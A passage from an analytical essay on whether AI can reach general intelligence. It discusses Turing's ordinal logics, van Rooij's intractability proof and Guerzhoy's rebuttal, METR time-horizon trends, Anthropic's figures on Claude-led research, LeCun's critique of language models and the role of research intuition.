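Turing asked what would happen if one kept enlarging the system. Adding to *F* the statement that *F* is consistent produces a stronger system. This system does not prove its own consistency either, so one adds the statement that it is consistent, and so on. After infinitely many rounds, one can combine everything added so far into a single system and repeat the process from there.

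He proved that for every true statement of the form "every whole number passes this test", where a program can run the test on any given number, some sequence of additions leads to a proof just after the first infinite round. Mathematicians have shown that the Riemann hypothesis can be written in this form.

The difficulty is choosing the sequence. A program has to describe the infinite rounds. Many programs appear to do so, but no mechanical procedure can always tell which are legitimate. Turing assigned that judgement to intuition. His proof also depends on a trick in which the program that works for a particular statement has the truth of that statement built into how it runs. Recognising that the program is legitimate can therefore be as hard as solving the original problem.

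Turing showed that no single mechanical procedure can replace intuition everywhere in mathematics without ever making a mistake. He did not show that human intuition is free of mistakes either. A mathematician who is usually right about which axioms to add has a fallible skill, and Turing's theorem does not prevent a machine from acquiring such a skill.

### Is learning to behave like a person intractable?

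Van Rooij and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a computation, but claim to prove that engineers still cannot build it by training a machine on data. The problem they consider is computable but *intractable*, meaning the work required grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could finish it.

The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, she may use any learning method anyone ever invents, and a suitable program definitely exists. Each situation is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and the program she is looking for has a maximum length.

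Her target is very low. She needs only some reasonable chance of finding a program that picks human behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it shrinks no faster than

1/*n*ᵈ

for some fixed number *d*. If guessing is right half the time, *n* is 100 and *d* is 2, then being right 50.01 per cent of the time is enough.

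The proof relates her task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1. The solver knows in advance that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to find out which.

If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, it could also be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. One could run the method on examples from the source, test the resulting program on fresh examples, and repeat this several times. If the best program did better than guessing, a perfect program must exist. Otherwise, it almost certainly does not. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is at least as hard as a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. If they are right, Dr. Ingenia has no fast learning method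 either.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-level AI is not inevitable, and that any system engineers build soon will be a "decoy" that behaves differently from people in an enormous number of situations. They also reject a gradual approach, because if engineers could learn separate human abilities and combine them efficiently, that would be an efficient way to learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

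Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof is about the wrong data. Dr. Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour in the informal description, but in the proof they can come from any source that a program can sample quickly. The theorem shows that no fast method learns from every such source, which leaves open whether a fast method could learn from human behaviour.

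Suppose a program encrypts each string with a secret key and uses one bit of the result as the label. The program can produce examples quickly, and anyone with the key can predict every label, but without the key no known method does noticeably better than guessing. Human behaviour has much more structure, since people playing chess mostly make legal moves and people writing English mostly produce recognisable sentences.

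Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, and conclude that no machine can learn to label them. Neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out a machine learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture is brighter than a certain average.

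He compares the mistake to one about logic puzzles in which the solver must set many switches to satisfy a list of conditions. Such puzzles are intractable in general, but there is a fast method when every condition mentions only two switches, so showing that a particular puzzle is hard requires examining that puzzle.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (June 2026) gives the same warning about an older theorem, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's result on networks with two hidden units and one output. A network of about that size could tell whether a baby showed exactly one of two signs. Deciding whether any weights make such a network classify every example correctly is intractable in the worst case. Engineers still train far larger networks every day, because they don't face the worst case and don't need every example to be right. The theorem does show that training may fail to find good weights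 even when they exist.

The intractability theorem might be repaired by finding human behaviour that really is as unpredictable as encryption, but encrypting messages by hand would not be enough. If the key is secret, other people can't predict the result either, so a machine's failure to do so would not show that it lacked anything human. Guerzhoy thinks that a successful repair would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, the kinds of pattern that a learning method finds easily. Networks for images learn quickly partly because their design suits pictures, and a child presumably learns quickly from other people because evolution has supplied a suitable starting point.

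He does not claim that a practical method can learn human behaviour. Nobody has proved this, and perhaps no one will ever find the right inductive bias, but the theorem gives no reason to expect failure.

Even a repaired theorem would have limited relevance to general intelligence, because it is about imitating people. A system could do all the intellectual work that people do without responding to each situation as a person would. For example, AlphaGo's most famous move, which a human player would almost never have chosen, helped it win the game.

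### Reading the trends

If no proof settles the matter, the rate of progress is the obvious evidence to consider. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

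METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The figure for Mythos Preview is thus a lower bound, and the chart can no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

The trend may not hold, but it can be extended to longer tasks. Choosing a ten-year line of research involves about 20,000 working hours, which is 1,250 times as long as 16 hours, or a little over ten doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the rate Anthropic gave in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), models would reach that length in about three and a half years. At the slower rate of seven months, which METR found for 2019 to 2025, they would take six years.

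This is the kind of inference called the first-step fallacy. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have results that someone can check, whereas a ten-year research programme has neither advantage. The horizon is also measured at a 50 per cent success rate, and an AI agent may be reliable only on much shorter tasks. In a simple model that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would then succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about five hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on those of up to 14 minutes.

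Anthropic tracks how much of its own AI research Claude does, which is closer to the question of general intelligence. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic chose the definition and its own models made the ratings, so the figure is less reliable than an outside measurement would be. The increase is still too large to attribute to the definition, unless the way the models rated the work changed a great deal over that period.

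Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. If 26 per cent of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Doubling the pace in this way would require half of the work to become instantaneous. The remaining human work limits the pace, and if that work is mostly deciding what to try and judging what the results mean, the sceptic is right about the bottleneck.

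Yann LeCun, who pioneered the neural networks now used to recognise images, calls language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that text leaves out most of what people learn from the physical world. He estimates that a child's optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours, has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model.

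The comparison shows little about how much of that visual data is useful, since one second of vision is usually much like the next. But LeCun's criticism is a good example of a reasonable first-step objection, because he names what he thinks is missing and proposes a way to supply it. He wants networks that learn to predict what will happen in the world, in terms more abstract than individual pixels. Engineers would still train them on data and improve them by experiment. If he is right, improving language models won't lead to general intelligence, but gradual engineering of other systems may.

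### Does finding the next method take human intuition?

Switching approaches looks like the least gradual part of AI research. Somebody has to suspect that neural networks deserve another decade of work, or that a promising line of research is finished. Sutton's advice to build methods that discover things still leaves people to find those methods.

This is less of a problem for gradual engineering than it may seem, because engineers have intuitions too. The approach requires measurable changes but not a theory of intelligence, so engineers can follow hunches about what to try. In a 2020 paper, Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, compared several small changes to its design and found that some worked better. He offered no explanation and attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Many language models now use versions of one of those changes.

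Engineers need more intuition when experiments cost more. Suppose one idea in 1,000 works. If each test costs $1,000, finding a good idea by random trial costs about $1 million. If each test costs $10 million, the same search costs about $10 billion. A researcher whose hunches are right one time in 20 reduces that to about $200 million. Laboratories therefore test ideas on small models first, but these tests miss ideas that help only at a large scale.

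Small experiments also fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning a reliable intuition, since a researcher can try many ideas and often see the results within days. A machine could learn under the same conditions. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method previously known. It also improved software that Google uses to train its models.

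People wrote the goal and the test that AlphaEvolve began with. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that what it calls an automated research intern can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that "people still set our research priorities". The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were better at engineering than at producing research that the original researchers would accept. For now, people supply most of the judgement about which questions to pursue. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it might take years to find out whether a research direction that such a system chose was good.
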